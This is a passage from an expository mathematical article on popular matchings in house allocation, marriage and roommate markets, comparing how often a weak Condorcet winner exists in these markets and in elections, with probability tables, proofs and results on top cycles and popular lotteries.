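| 0.4 | 999 | 985 | 925 | 806 | 685 | 243 | 53 | 51 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 990 | 946 | 863 | 782 | 531 | 346 | 302 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 974 | 879 | 798 | 675 | 787 | 759 |

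Without ties, going from three to six houses per list lowers the number of markets with a popular matching from 884 to 64. Ties raise the number substantially, but only if they are very common. At a tie probability of 0.8, an agent with a long list has five equally good first choices on average, and 759 of 1,000 markets with full lists have a popular matching. At 0.4, the agent has fewer than two on average, and only 51 of the markets have a popular matching.

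Abraham and colleagues conclude that popular matchings exist with good probability when ties are frequent, and they consider frequent ties likely in practice. Someone who must rank a hundred apartments is probably indifferent between many of them. But the simulated ties are independent across agents. If everyone puts the same three apartments in the top group, ties do little to reduce competition for them.

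### Why 1.42 houses per agent are enough

Abraham and colleagues simulated only markets with equal numbers of agents and houses. Mahdian studied markets with more houses than agents, such as a DVD rental service with more discs than subscribers, and found a sharp threshold at about 1.42 houses per agent. As the market grows, the probability that a popular matching exists approaches one if the ratio stays above this threshold and zero if it stays below.

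When n agents choose among αn houses, where α is the number of houses per agent, a given house is nobody's first choice with probability (1 − 1/(αn))ⁿ. In a large market this is close to e^(−1/α), so about αe^(−1/α)n houses are available as s-houses.

Now explore one connected piece of the drawing, starting from any line and following it to the agent's first choice.

1. The n lines have their first-choice ends spread at random over αn houses. So the house at the end of this line has, on average, 1/α other lines.
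2. Each of those lines leads to an s-house. The n lines share αe^(−1/α)n possible s-houses, so each s-house reached has, on average, e^(1/α)/α further lines.
3. Two steps therefore multiply the number of lines by (1/α) × (e^(1/α)/α) = e^(1/α)/α².

If this factor is below one, the exploration soon dies out. All pieces are small, and a small piece is very unlikely to contain two loops, which is what it takes to have more lines than points. If the factor is above one, the exploration has a real chance of continuing until it has reached a fixed share of all the houses. The drawing then contains one giant piece with many loops, and no popular matching exists. The boundary is where the factor equals one:

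α² = e^(1/α), which gives α ≈ 1.42.

The factor is e (about 2.7) with one house per agent, far above the boundary, and about 0.4 with two.

Branching arguments like this leave gaps, because the steps of the exploration are not quite independent and the number of s-houses is random. Mahdian's proof for ratios above the threshold avoids these gaps by counting patterns. A piece with more than one loop must contain either two points joined by three separate paths or two loops joined by a path, and the expected number of such patterns tends to zero.

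Mahdian only sketched a proof for ratios below the threshold. He set aside a small share of the agents and showed that the rest already form a giant piece. At least two of the agents set aside almost certainly have both their first choice and their s-house in this piece, and each adds a loop. Ruangwises and Itoh later worked out the branching argument as part of a more general theorem.

Under the impartial culture, adding candidates to an election makes a Condorcet winner less likely, because a winner must beat each new rival. Adding houses makes a popular matching more likely, even though it greatly increases the number of possible matchings. A new house creates rival matchings, but it may also give someone a fallback that nobody else needs.

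### Short lists and ties

Shorter lists lower the threshold. Ruangwises and Itoh analysed markets in which every agent lists k houses at random. An agent's last resort is her s-house if all the other k − 1 houses on her list are someone's first choice, which has probability (1 − e^(−1/α))^(k−1). Nobody else competes for her last resort, so her line leads nowhere and cannot join two pieces together. Only the remaining agents, a share β = 1 − (1 − e^(−1/α))^(k−1), contribute to the growth of a piece. There are β times as many relevant lines at each of the two steps, so the factor becomes β²e^(1/α)/α², and the threshold lies where

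αe^(−1/(2α)) = 1 − (1 − e^(−1/α))^(k−1).

The threshold is about 1.24 houses per agent for lists of four, 1.34 for lists of five, and nearly 1.42 for lists of ten. For lists of three or fewer, the factor is below one even with only as many houses as agents, so a popular matching almost surely exists in a large market.

With equal numbers of agents and houses, lists of three have a factor of 0.98 and only just meet the theorem's condition. Large pieces are therefore still fairly common in a market of moderate size. This explains why 116 of the 1,000 simulated markets with a hundred agents and lists of three had no popular matching, although the theorem guarantees one in the limit.

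Agents can do badly even when a popular matching is very likely to exist. If each of a hundred agents lists only one of a hundred houses, chosen at random, a popular matching always exists, but about 37 agents get nothing.

Mahdian expected ties to lower the threshold as well, and the simulations support this. Mahdian also argued that the theorem covers many markets with ties, because we can break all ties arbitrarily and any matching that is then popular is also popular under the original preferences. This is not true in general, as the earlier example of Ann's tie between two houses shows, so the argument does not prove that ties help.

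### Strict winners are rare

A strict Condorcet winner must beat every other assignment, including those that differ from it by a single swap. Only the two agents who swap houses care about such a change, so the winner beats the swapped assignment only if both prefer their original houses. Every agent must therefore prefer her own house to everyone else's, so each has her favourite and all first choices differ.

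There are nⁿ possible combinations of first choices, and in n! of them every agent has a different favourite. The probability of a strict winner is therefore n!/nⁿ, which is 22.2% for three agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. By contrast, in an election with an odd number of voters and strict rankings, every weak winner is also strict.

### The same rankings as votes and as wishes

A profile of three rankings of a, b and c can describe three voters ranking candidates or three agents ranking houses. Of the 216 possible profiles, 12 have no weak Condorcet winner as elections and 6 have none as house markets. No profile is in both groups. In the 12, each option is ranked first, second and third once, so in the market each agent can get her favourite house. In the 6, all three rankings are the same, so the election has a unanimous winner.

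The table extends this comparison to larger n. The election figures for three, five and seven voters, and those for very many voters with up to ten candidates, come from Harrison-Trainor.

| n | Markets with a popular assignment | Markets with a strict winner | Elections with n voters and n candidates that have a weak winner | Elections with n candidates and very many voters that have a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
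| 3 | 97.2% | 22.2% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 9.4% | 99.96% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 3.8% | 80.0% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 74.5% | 0.6% | 68.2% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 0.04% | | 51.1% |
| 100 | 0.0008% | almost 0 | | 8.8% |

With three, five or seven agents, markets have a weak Condorcet winner more often than elections of the same size. With four, the election has one much more often because four voters can tie. Four voters never produce a cycle of three candidates. A cycle of four candidates needs four wins by three votes to one, or twelve votes in total, and each voter can supply at most three. So the voters must all rank the candidates in order around the same circle, each starting from a different candidate. There are 6 such circles and 24 ways to distribute the rankings, so the election has no weak Condorcet winner in 144 cases, compared with 24,264 for the market.

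Ties also complicate the comparison at ten. The market's 56.2% is close to the 51.1% for a large electorate, but exact ties hardly ever occur in a large electorate, while ten voters can tie. If a candidate beats all others among nine voters, adding a tenth can at worst turn a win into a tie, so a weak winner with ten voters is at least as likely as a strict winner with nine. It is probably much more likely, in which case weak winners are already less common in a market of ten than in an election of ten.

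Random markets and elections with large electorates, where ties do not matter, are about equally likely to have a winner at n = 12, and for larger n the probability for markets quickly becomes much lower. The normal approximation that gives 91.2% for three candidates works for any number of candidates. For a hundred, the probability of a winner is 100 times the probability that 99 normal variables, each pair with correlation 1/3, are all positive, or about 8.8%. The probability is higher for small committees: Sauermann's formula gives about 28% for three voters and a hundred candidates, although the true value is slightly lower. A market of a hundred has a popular assignment in about one in 130,000 cases.

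The decline is so much steeper in house markets because a conflict among a few agents can prevent a popular assignment for the whole market. In a market of 100 agents, three who compete for the same two houses can do this even if the other 97 are easy to satisfy, and a larger market has more places where such a conflict can happen. In an election, a cycle among a few candidates doesn't rule out a weak Condorcet winner if another candidate beats all of them.

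### As many candidates as assignments

Markets and elections can also be compared with the same number of alternatives. Three agents and three houses have six assignments, so the corresponding election has three voters and six candidates. It has a Condorcet winner with probability 79.8%, compared with 97.2% for the market. Five agents and five houses have 120 assignments. For three voters and 120 candidates, Sauermann's formula gives a probability of about 25%, and in Harrison-Trainor's figures five voters always have a winner less often than three. The probability for the five-agent market is 87.1%.

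By this measure, restricting voters to selfish preferences over houses makes a weak Condorcet winner much more likely to exist. Comparing equal numbers of houses and candidates shows whether dividing ten offices is harder than electing one of ten candidates. The effect of the restriction itself can be seen only by comparing the house market with an election that has as many candidates as there are allocations, so that each alternative faces the same number of rivals in both.

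However, even a severe restriction on preferences may not make much difference. Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017), in *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, studied votes on packages of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pass each of three bills. They assumed separable preferences, meaning that a voter's opinion on one bill does not depend on whether the others pass.

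| Number of bills | Packages | Separable rankings | All strict rankings | Condorcet winner, separable | Condorcet winner, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 40,320 | about 59% | about 58% |

These figures are for a very large number of voters, with every ranking in the domain equally likely. With three bills, the restriction excludes more than 99.7% of all rankings but changes the probability by only about half a percentage point, which is within the simulation's margin of error.

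A Condorcet winner can still fail to exist because voters may trade support across bills. Each bill on its own has a majority for or against it, and only the package that follows all these majorities can be a Condorcet winner. But that package loses if some voters give way on a bill they care little about in return for support on another. Under the impartial anonymous culture, in which voters tend to agree somewhat, separability helps more with two bills, raising the probability of a winner from 83.8% to 87.5%.

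### Are cycles more frequent among assignments?

Brandt and colleagues state in a footnote that majority cycles are "even more frequent in assignment than they are in social choice". They cite the shares of profiles with popular assignments and with Condorcet winners in simulations with a hundred agents. The statement is right for a hundred agents and a hundred candidates, since the share of profiles with a popular assignment is 0.0008%, far below any of the election figures. It is wrong for three, five or seven agents when the election has as many voters and as many candidates as there are agents. For three or five agents, it is also wrong when the election has as many candidates as there are assignments.

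Their later results fit this picture. They note that many profiles with few agents have popular assignments, which is true of the five- and seven-agent markets they examined by computer. They also say in their conclusion that popular assignments rarely exist, and this is true of large markets.

The footnote also equates having a cycle with having no weak Condorcet winner. A profile with a cycle may still have a weak Condorcet winner, as in the market where the three agents have the rankings of the standard Condorcet paradox.

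| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b | c |
| Second choice | b | c | a |
| Third choice | c | a | b |

The assignment (a, b, c) gives everyone her favourite and beats all the others. But three of the others form a cycle in which (a, c, b) beats (b, a, c), (b, a, c) beats (c, b, a), and (c, b, a) beats (a, c, b), each by two votes to one.

Twelve of the 216 profiles have this form, and in another six all the agents agree. At least 18 markets with three agents therefore contain a cycle, compared with 12 elections with three voters and three candidates. So the statement holds even for three agents if it is about whether a cycle occurs anywhere, although markets of this size lack a weak winner only half as often as elections do.

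Every market with thirteen or more agents and equally many houses contains a majority cycle, even if all the agents have different favourites and a strict winner exists. Any three houses can be ordered in six ways, so among thirteen agents at least three must order them the same way. If those three agents are given the three houses, rotating the houses among them while everyone else stays put produces a majority cycle. By contrast, an election with thirteen voters has no cycle if they all agree.

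### What happens when people tend to agree

Elections have Condorcet winners far more often than the impartial culture predicts, because real voters agree more than voters who rank candidates at random. In house markets, by contrast, more agreement about the houses makes a weak Condorcet winner less likely.

For three agents the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each agent draws her ranking independently from the same population, in which the six rankings have shares p₁ to p₆. No popular assignment exists if all three draw the same ranking, which happens with probability p₁³ + p₂³ + … + p₆³. This sum is smallest when all six shares are equal, so the impartial culture gives three agents the best possible chance of a popular assignment. Tsetlin and colleagues found that, for large electorates and three candidates, the impartial culture gives the worst chance of a Condorcet winner, provided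 that the population itself has no cycle.

Suppose half the population shares one ranking and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining five. Compared with a population spread evenly over all six rankings, the probability of a cycle with three voters and three candidates falls from 5.6% to 3.6%, while the probability that no popular assignment exists with three agents and three houses rises from 2.8% to 13%.

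## Marriages and roommates: what changes when both partners vote

When people are matched with each other instead of with houses, everyone being matched votes, and each person still cares only about her own partner. In the standard marriage market, men and women rank the members of the other group and prefer anyone on their list to being single. The alternatives are matchings, which form couples and may leave some people single. If all rankings are strict, a weak Condorcet winner always exists, even if all the men rank the women in the same order.

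### Stable matchings

Two people form a blocking pair if they prefer each other to what they have, because they could leave their partners for each other. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. In the following market, the men have the same rankings as the three agents who all wanted house a most.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 1, 2 and 3 | a | b | c |
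| Women a and c | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman b | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed that every marriage market has a stable matching, and gave a procedure for finding one. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. The rejected men then propose to their next choice. Here all three men propose to a, who keeps man 1. Men 2 and 3 then propose to b, who keeps man 3, and finally man 2 proposes to c, who accepts. The result, written like an assignment of houses, is (a, c, b).

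The procedure ends because no man proposes to the same woman twice. Its result is stable because a man who prefers another woman to his wife has already proposed to her. She turned him down for someone she liked better, and any later change of partner was to someone she liked even more.

### Why a stable matching never loses

Gärdenfors proved in 1975 that every stable matching is a weak Condorcet winner if all rankings are strict. Huang and Kavitha give a short proof in *Popular Matchings in the Stable Marriage Problem* by examining the couples in a rival matching.

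Suppose a couple in the rival matching are not together in the stable one. They cannot both prefer the rival, since they would then be a blocking pair. If one votes for the rival, the other votes against it, because both have changed partners and no one is indifferent between two partners. Couples who are together in both matchings abstain, and people who are single under the rival either abstain or vote against it. So the rival never gets more votes than the stable matching.

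The table compares (a, c, b) with the other five ways to marry everyone. Each entry lists the votes for (a, c, b) first.

| Rival matching | Men's votes | Women's votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | 1 : 1 | 2 : 0 | 3 : 1 |
| (b, a, c) | 2 : 1 | 3 : 0 | 5 : 1 |
| (b, c, a) | 1 : 1 | 2 : 0 | 3 : 1 |
| (c, a, b) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 2 |
| (c, b, a) | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 3 : 3 |

The men vote as they do in the three-house market, where (a, c, b) loses to (c, b, a) by two votes to one because men 2 and 3 each move up one place and only man 1 does worse. Here the women also vote. Woman a prefers man 1 to man 3, and woman b prefers man 3 to man 2, so both vote against (c, b, a). Woman c prefers it because she gets man 1, so the result is a 3–3 tie.

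Every marriage market with strict rankings has a stable matching and therefore a weak Condorcet winner. If three men and three women each rank everyone on the other side, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible profiles, all of which have a weak Condorcet winner. Three agents ranking three houses can form only 216 profiles, but six of these have no weak Condorcet winner.

### Winners that are not stable

In the same market, (c, a, b) is also a weak Condorcet winner, although man 1 and woman a prefer each other to their partners. Both would vote to marry each other, but their two votes are offset by those of man 2 and woman c, who would each lose their favourite and vote against the change even if they could marry each other.

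A blocking pair can always force at least a tie in this way, because only the two partners they leave can be worse off. A strict Condorcet winner must therefore be stable. The converse is false, since (a, c, b) is stable but ties in two votes.

If people find some members of the other group unacceptable, popular matchings can differ in size. Huang and Kavitha give an example with two men and two women. Man 1 prefers a to b and man 2 accepts only a, while woman a prefers 1 to 2 and woman b accepts only 1. The only stable matching marries 1 to a and leaves the other two single. Marrying 1 to b and 2 to a gives everyone a partner. This matching ties with the stable one, two votes to two, and is also popular. Huang and Kavitha prove that stable matchings are always the smallest popular ones, so someone who wants to place as many trainees as possible may prefer a popular matching that is not stable.

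Gärdenfors's theorem guarantees an unbeaten matching, but other matchings can still form majority cycles. Cseh's survey has an example with four men and four women.

| Man | Ranking | Woman | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | a, b, d | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | b | c | 1 |
| 4 | a | d | 2 |

Four of the matchings with three couples form a cycle. In the next table, each matching beats the one below it, and the last beats the first.

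| Matching | Votes for it against the next | Votes for the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–c, 2–a, 3–b | 2, 3, a | 4, b |
| 1–c, 2–b, 4–a | 2, b, c | 1, d |
| 1–b, 2–d, 4–a | 1, 4, b | 3, a |
| 1–a, 2–d, 3–b | 1, a, d | 2, c |

There are nevertheless three popular matchings: two stable ones with two couples each, and one that gives everyone a partner.

### If one side becomes indifferent

Suppose the three women in the first market stop caring which man they marry. They then abstain in every vote between matchings that marry everyone, so only the men's votes count. The men vote as they did in the three-house market, and each of these six matchings loses to another by two votes to one. Leaving people single doesn't help, because an unmarried man and an unmarried woman would both vote to marry each other.

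All six matchings are stable under the definition above, since an indifferent woman never prefers another man to her husband. Stability therefore no longer implies popularity. The proof of that implication requires that whenever someone gains from a change, their new partner votes against it, but an indifferent partner abstains.

In this market, one woman with a strict ranking is enough to restore a weak Condorcet winner. Any matching that gives her the man she likes best is one. If two men swap wives, their votes cancel out because all the men have the same ranking. If all three men rotate, two of them may vote for the change, but the woman loses her favourite and votes against it with the third man, so the result is a tie.

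If all the men and women have strict rankings, a popular matching always exists. If the men have strict rankings but every woman is indifferent between the men she accepts, a computer can quickly determine whether one exists. But if only some of the women are indifferent and the rest have strict rankings, the question is NP-complete, according to Cseh's survey. This means that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed matching is popular, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

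Connor and colleagues point out that the guarantee for marriages requires equal votes as well as strict rankings. In the first market, suppose each man has four votes and each woman has one. The rotation that benefits two men then gets at least eight votes, while the third man and all three women have only seven. Every matching therefore loses to another, whatever the women's rankings are.

### Three students and one double room

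In the roommates problem there is only one group, such as students who will share double rooms, and any two of them can form a pair. Suppose there are three students, a, b and c, where a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. All three would rather share than live alone, but one is always left out.

| Current pair | Pair that beats it | Votes for the change | Vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
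| a and b | b and c | b, c | a |
| b and c | c and a | c, a | b |
| c and a | a and b | a, b | c |

If all three live alone, a proposal for any two of them to share wins by two votes to none. Every matching therefore loses to another, so there is no weak Condorcet winner. The students' rankings of the three pairs follow the same pattern as the voters' rankings of the three candidates in the standard example.

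Gärdenfors's argument does not require two groups. Kim-Sau Chung observed in 2000 that any stable matching among roommates with strict rankings is also popular. But with roommates, unlike marriages, a stable matching may not exist. There is none in the example, because the student who is left out can always attract one of the other two.

Jimmy Tan showed in 1991 that circles of this kind are the only obstacle to a stable matching. As Mertens (2015) explains in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem*, people can always be arranged in pairs and circles, with at most one person left alone, so that two conditions hold. First, everyone in a circle of three or more prefers the neighbour on one side to the neighbour on the other, always in the same direction. Second, no two people who are not neighbours both prefer each other to their partner or, if they are in a circle, to their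 less preferred neighbour. An even circle can split into pairs without creating a blocking pair, but an odd circle cannot. A stable matching exists exactly when there is no odd circle of three or more.

Marriages are different because a circle in a marriage market must alternate between men and women, so it always has an even number of people.

### Popular matchings without stable ones

If a fourth student, d, joins the three in the example and they all rank her last, there is still no stable matching, because d's roommate and one of the other two would always rather share with each other. But the matching in which d shares with her favourite is popular. Two of the other three students may still vote for a change, but the third and d then vote against it, so the vote is tied.

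A weak Condorcet winner always exists with four students. They can form two pairs in only three ways, so they are like four voters ranking three candidates, who never produce a majority cycle. *Popular Matchings in Complete Graphs* (Cseh and Kavitha, 2018) gives an example in which d ranks a first, b second and c third. Two matchings are popular, one where d shares with a and one where d shares with b.

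In larger groups, a blocking pair again adds two votes for a change, while the two partners they leave may cost two. Huang and Kavitha show that a matching fails to be popular exactly when some chain of changes tips this balance. In such a chain, people leave their partners for new ones, and in every new pair at least one of the two gains. The change wins in the following cases:

- The chain includes a blocking pair and closes into a loop, so nobody ends up alone.
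- It includes two blocking pairs, which add four votes, while the people at its ends cost at most two.
- It includes a blocking pair and starts with someone who was alone, so only the person at the other end can end up without a partner.

Cseh and Kavitha note that a popular matching must be stable when a group has an odd number of people and everyone accepts everyone else. In such a group, someone is always without a roommate. Suppose Carol is alone, and Ann and Bob are a blocking pair. If Ann and Bob move in together and Carol takes in Ann's former roommate, all three gain and at most the two former roommates lose. If Carol is herself part of the blocking pair, she and her new roommate gain and at most one person loses. In both cases more people gain than lose, so an unstable matching cannot be popular.

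### How often roommates have a winner

Because of this equivalence, Mertens's exact probabilities for stable matchings also give the frequency of weak Condorcet winners in odd groups. These probabilities assume the impartial culture, as do the figures in the last column for equal numbers of agents and houses.

| Number of people | Roommates with a stable matching | Roommates with a popular matching | House markets with a popular assignment |
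|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 100% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 87.1% |
| 6 | 93.3% | at least 93.3% | 80.9% |
| 7 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 91.0% | at least 91.0% | 68.2% |
| 9 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 89.1% | at least 89.1% | 56.2% |

Going from nine people to ten more than doubles the probability of a stable matching. Mertens attributes the low probability for odd groups to the person left over, who is happy to share with anybody and so can easily break up other pairs. With up to ten people, roommate problems have a weak Condorcet winner more often than house markets of the same size when the number of people is even, and less often when it is odd.

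The probability that an even-sized group has a stable matching falls slowly as the group grows. In simulations for *Stable Roommates Problem with Random Preferences* (Mertens, 2014), a stable matching existed in 64.7% of groups of 96 people, 38.3% of groups of 1,024 and 8.5% of groups of 458,752. The results fit a conjectured formula in which the probability is about 2.17 divided by the fourth root of the number of people, so it halves when the group grows sixteenfold.

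Dan Gusfield and Robert Irving conjectured in 1989 that the probability tends to zero. Chin and Michelen (2026) proved this in *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution*, showing that the probability is at most n to the power −1/17 for sufficiently large n. This bound falls much more slowly than the simulated figures. For a million people, the bound would be 44%, while Mertens's formula gives 7%.

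The average number of stable matchings per market approaches √e, or about 1.65, even though the share of markets with any stable matching tends to zero. Chin and Michelen reconcile these facts by showing that a large market with one stable matching usually has many. In a stable matching, there are typically several small, separate groups whose members can exchange roommates without making the matching unstable. Each group can do so independently, so every additional group doubles the number of stable matchings. The number of groups grows like log n, so the number of stable matchings grows like a power of n. Since the average stays below two, markets with any stable matching must be rare.

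This does not settle how often a weak Condorcet winner exists in large even groups, because a popular matching may exist without a stable one. The available simulations suggest that such cases are uncommon, but they cover only odd groups. In *Polynomially Tractable Cases in the Popular Roommates Problem*, Bérczi-Kovács, Cseh and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 markets for each of several group sizes, in which people could find some of the others unacceptable. With seven people, each of whom accepted at least four others, 60.9% of the markets had a popular matching, and only 18 of the 100,000 had a popular matching but no stable one. When people could accept as few as one other person, 96.2% had a popular matching, including 1,641 markets without a stable one. Shorter lists make a weak Condorcet winner more likely, as they do for houses.

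### Why the roommates question is hard for a computer

In 1985, Irving published a fast test for stable matchings among roommates. If the test finds one, a popular matching also exists. If it finds none, the result doesn't settle whether a popular matching exists when the group has an even number of people or when some people find others unacceptable.

In 2018, Faenza, Kavitha and colleagues, in *Popular Matchings and Limits to Tractability*, and Gupta, Misra and colleagues, in *Popular Matching in Roommates Setting is NP-hard*, independently proved that deciding whether a popular matching exists among roommates is NP-complete. For houses, the test based on first choices and s-houses is fast. A computer can also quickly check whether a particular matching of roommates is popular by looking for the chains that Huang and Kavitha describe, but finding a popular one among the enormous number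 of candidates is hard.

Gupta and colleagues build their proof from "troublemaker triangles", groups of three in which one person must have a partner outside the group for a popular matching to exist. They connect many of these triangles so that the choice of who gets an outside partner in one restricts the choices elsewhere. A popular matching then exists only if all these choices are compatible, and finding compatible choices amounts to solving a version of a known NP-complete problem. That problem requires selecting points in a network so that every line has a selected point on at least one end, with exactly one point selected from certain pairs and exactly two from certain triples.

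Both proofs use markets in which people find some of the others unacceptable. Cseh and Kavitha then showed that the question is just as hard when everyone ranks everyone else, provided the number of people is even. If the number is odd, only stable matchings can be popular, so Irving's test gives the answer quickly. Cseh and Kavitha know of no other natural problem of this kind that switches between easy and hard depending on whether the number of participants is odd or even.

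## Markets with no weak Condorcet winner: how far the cycles reach and what can still be chosen

A group that keeps approving changes to an assignment can end up with one that is worse for everyone than the first. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven agents and seven houses. The table shows the agents' rankings and a series of four votes, each on a new assignment.

| Agent | Ranking | Start | After vote 1 | After vote 2 | After vote 3 | After vote 4 |
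|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f, b, d, e, c, a, g | e | b | g | g | g |
| 2 | d, f, g, a, b, e, c | a | g | f | d | c |
| 3 | d, a, c, g, e, b, f | d | e | d | f | f |
| 4 | a, d, b, f, g, e, c | b | a | c | c | e |
| 5 | c, g, e, b, f, d, a | g | c | a | a | d |
| 6 | f, a, e, d, g, c, b | f | d | e | b | b |
| 7 | c, d, e, b, g, f, a | c | f | b | e | a |
| Votes for and against | | | 4 : 3 | 4 : 3 | 2 : 2 | 2 : 2 |

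At the start, each of the seven agents has one of her first four choices. At the end, five have their last choice and the other two have their second-to-last, so all seven would vote to return to the starting allocation.

The last two votes are ties, so the group reaches the final assignment only if a tied proposal passes. This is true of every route, because the final assignment doesn't beat any other. Only agents 4 and 5 could prefer it to another assignment, and only if they held c and a in that other assignment. But agents 2 and 7 hold c and a in the final assignment, and these are their last choices, so they would vote against it.

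The first two changes pass with real majorities. Afterwards, agent 4 has c and agent 5 has a. Each has the other's favourite, so both would be better off swapping.

This market has two weak Condorcet winners, (b, d, g, a, c, f, e) and (b, g, d, a, c, f, e). Neither loses to another assignment, but the group can still move away from them if tied proposals pass. The first ties 3–3 with (f, e, d, a, g, b, c), which ties 3–3 with the assignment after vote 1 in the table.

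### The top cycle

An assignment belongs to the top cycle if a group can reach it from every other assignment through a series of votes in which each new assignment wins or ties. Social choice theorists use the top cycle to narrow the alternatives when there is no Condorcet winner. In an election, the top cycle can have any number of members, even with only three voters. Brandt and colleagues prove that for n agents and n houses, with n at least 5, it can have only five possible sizes.

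| Size of the top cycle | Size for n = 5 | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All agents have different first choices. |
| 2 | 2 | Two agents have the same first choice and the same second choice. The others all have different first choices, and none of them ranks either of these two houses first. |
| n! − 2 | 118 | Neither of the conditions above holds. Two agents have the same last choice and the same second-to-last choice. The others all have different last choices, and none of them ranks either of these two houses last. |
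| n! − 1 | 119 | Neither of the first two conditions holds, and all agents have different last choices. |
| n! | 120 | None of the conditions above holds. |

The first two cases are markets with almost no conflict. Either everyone gets her favourite, or everyone does except one of two agents who want the same house.

In the next two cases, the top cycle leaves out only the worst assignments. If all last choices differ, the assignment that gives everyone her last choice loses to every other assignment, so no vote can lead to it. If two agents share their last two choices, two assignments are left out, which tie with each other and lose to all the rest.

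The last case is by far the most common. If the agents rank the houses at random, the top cycle contains all 120 assignments in about 88% of markets with five agents, and all 3,628,800 in about 99.9% of markets with ten. Of the five-agent markets, 87.1% have a weak Condorcet winner, but only 6.2% have a top cycle with one or two members.

The proof combines a computer search with an argument by hand. Five agents can form 9,078,630 profiles that differ by more than the names of the agents and houses. A program checked all of them in two days on a household computer.

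For six or more agents, the proof uses the fact that agents who keep their houses abstain, so if two assignments differ only in the houses of five agents, a series of votes that connects them in the five-agent market also works in the larger one. By chaining such steps, Brandt and colleagues show that outside the first two cases there is always an agent for whom every assignment that gives her favourite house to her is in the top cycle. They then extend this to every assignment that is a Pareto improvement on some other. Only the worst assignments remain, and the last three cases determine which of these are in the top cycle.

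There are a few exceptions in markets with three or four agents. With four agents, for example, the top cycle can also leave out exactly three assignments. When three agents rank three houses identically, the top cycle contains all six assignments, because ties connect the two majority cycles.

Brandt and colleagues conclude that someone who chooses the proposals can almost always lead a group from any assignment to any other. McKelvey's theorem about policies in two dimensions is similar, but its sequences consist only of strict majority wins, while these may need ties. The conclusion therefore applies when the group's chair may break ties in favour of a proposal. If ties leave the current assignment in place, a group that has reached a weak Condorcet winner stays there.

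### Narrowing the choice

The top cycle always includes every Pareto-optimal assignment. The proof uses serial dictatorships, in which agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining house. Every Pareto-optimal assignment results from some order of choosing.

If the last agent to choose moves to an earlier turn, only she can gain. If she gets a different house, somebody else gets a worse one. The old order's assignment therefore wins or ties against the new order's. Repeated moves of this kind can turn any order into any other, so a series of votes connects every pair of Pareto-optimal assignments in both directions. Every other assignment loses to a Pareto-optimal one, which completes the proof.

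A Pareto-optimal assignment also wins or ties against at least half of all assignments. Each possible change can be paired with its reverse, so that if Ann gets Bob's house in one, Bob gets Ann's in the other. If Ann prefers Bob's house to her own, Bob can't prefer hers to his, since they could then swap and both be better off. So if Ann gains from the change, Bob loses from the reverse. Each person who gains from a change therefore corresponds to a different person who loses from its reverse. If a majority supports the change, a majority opposes the reverse, so at most one of the two can beat the original assignment.

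Neither result holds in ordinary elections. A candidate whom one voter ranks first and everyone else ranks last is Pareto-optimal but can lose to all the others by a wide margin.

A group that wants a short list of candidates needs a stricter test. Assignment A covers assignment B if A beats B, A beats everything that B beats, and everything that beats A also beats B. The uncovered set consists of the assignments that no other assignment covers. Every assignment in this set is Pareto-optimal, but many Pareto-optimal assignments are not in it.

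Suppose agent 1 ranks the houses a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. If they choose in this order, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b and agent 3 is left with c. The result, (a, b, c), is Pareto-optimal, but agent 2 has taken her second choice, which is agent 3's favourite. The assignment (c, a, b) gives agents 2 and 3 their favourites and agent 1 her second choice. It never loses to another assignment, and it beats (a, b, c) by two votes to one. It also beats (b, c, a), the only assignment that (a, b, c) beats, by three votes to none, so it covers (a, b, c).

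Brandt and colleagues computed the uncovered set for every five-agent profile and found that it most often contained two of the 120 possible assignments. In a sample of 1,000 random seven-agent profiles, it most often contained two of 5,040.

A set this small would be useful if one could find its members quickly in larger markets. In February 2026, Brandt and colleagues listed this as an open problem and suggested a possible solution using rank-maximal assignments, which give as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second choice, and so on. With up to five agents, rank-maximal assignments are always uncovered. If this holds in general, the fast methods that already exist for finding rank-maximal assignments would also find uncovered ones.

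However, the uncovered set doesn't narrow the choice when all the agents rank the houses identically. Assignments can't cover one another in a cycle, so at least one is always uncovered. The assignments in such a market differ only in the agents' names, so if one is uncovered, all of them are. For the same reason, no rule that treats the agents equally can select a single assignment. The group has to choose at random, choose arbitrarily or add capacity.

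### Drawing lots

Suppose the three agents who all rank a above b above c draw one of the allocations (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), each with probability 1/3. Someone proposes (a, b, c) instead of the draw. We can compare the two by the average number of votes each would receive.

| Result of the draw | Votes for the result | Votes for (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | 0 | 0 |
| (b, c, a) | 1 | 2 |
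| (c, a, b) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The proposal ties with the lottery, as do the other two assignments in this cycle. The three assignments in the other cycle tie 1–1 with every possible result, so they tie with the lottery too.

A popular lottery receives, on average, at least as many votes as any assignment it is compared with. It also wins or ties against any other lottery, because a lottery's average vote is an average over assignments. Kavitha, Mestre and Nasre showed in 2011 that a popular lottery always exists, even when no popular assignment does.

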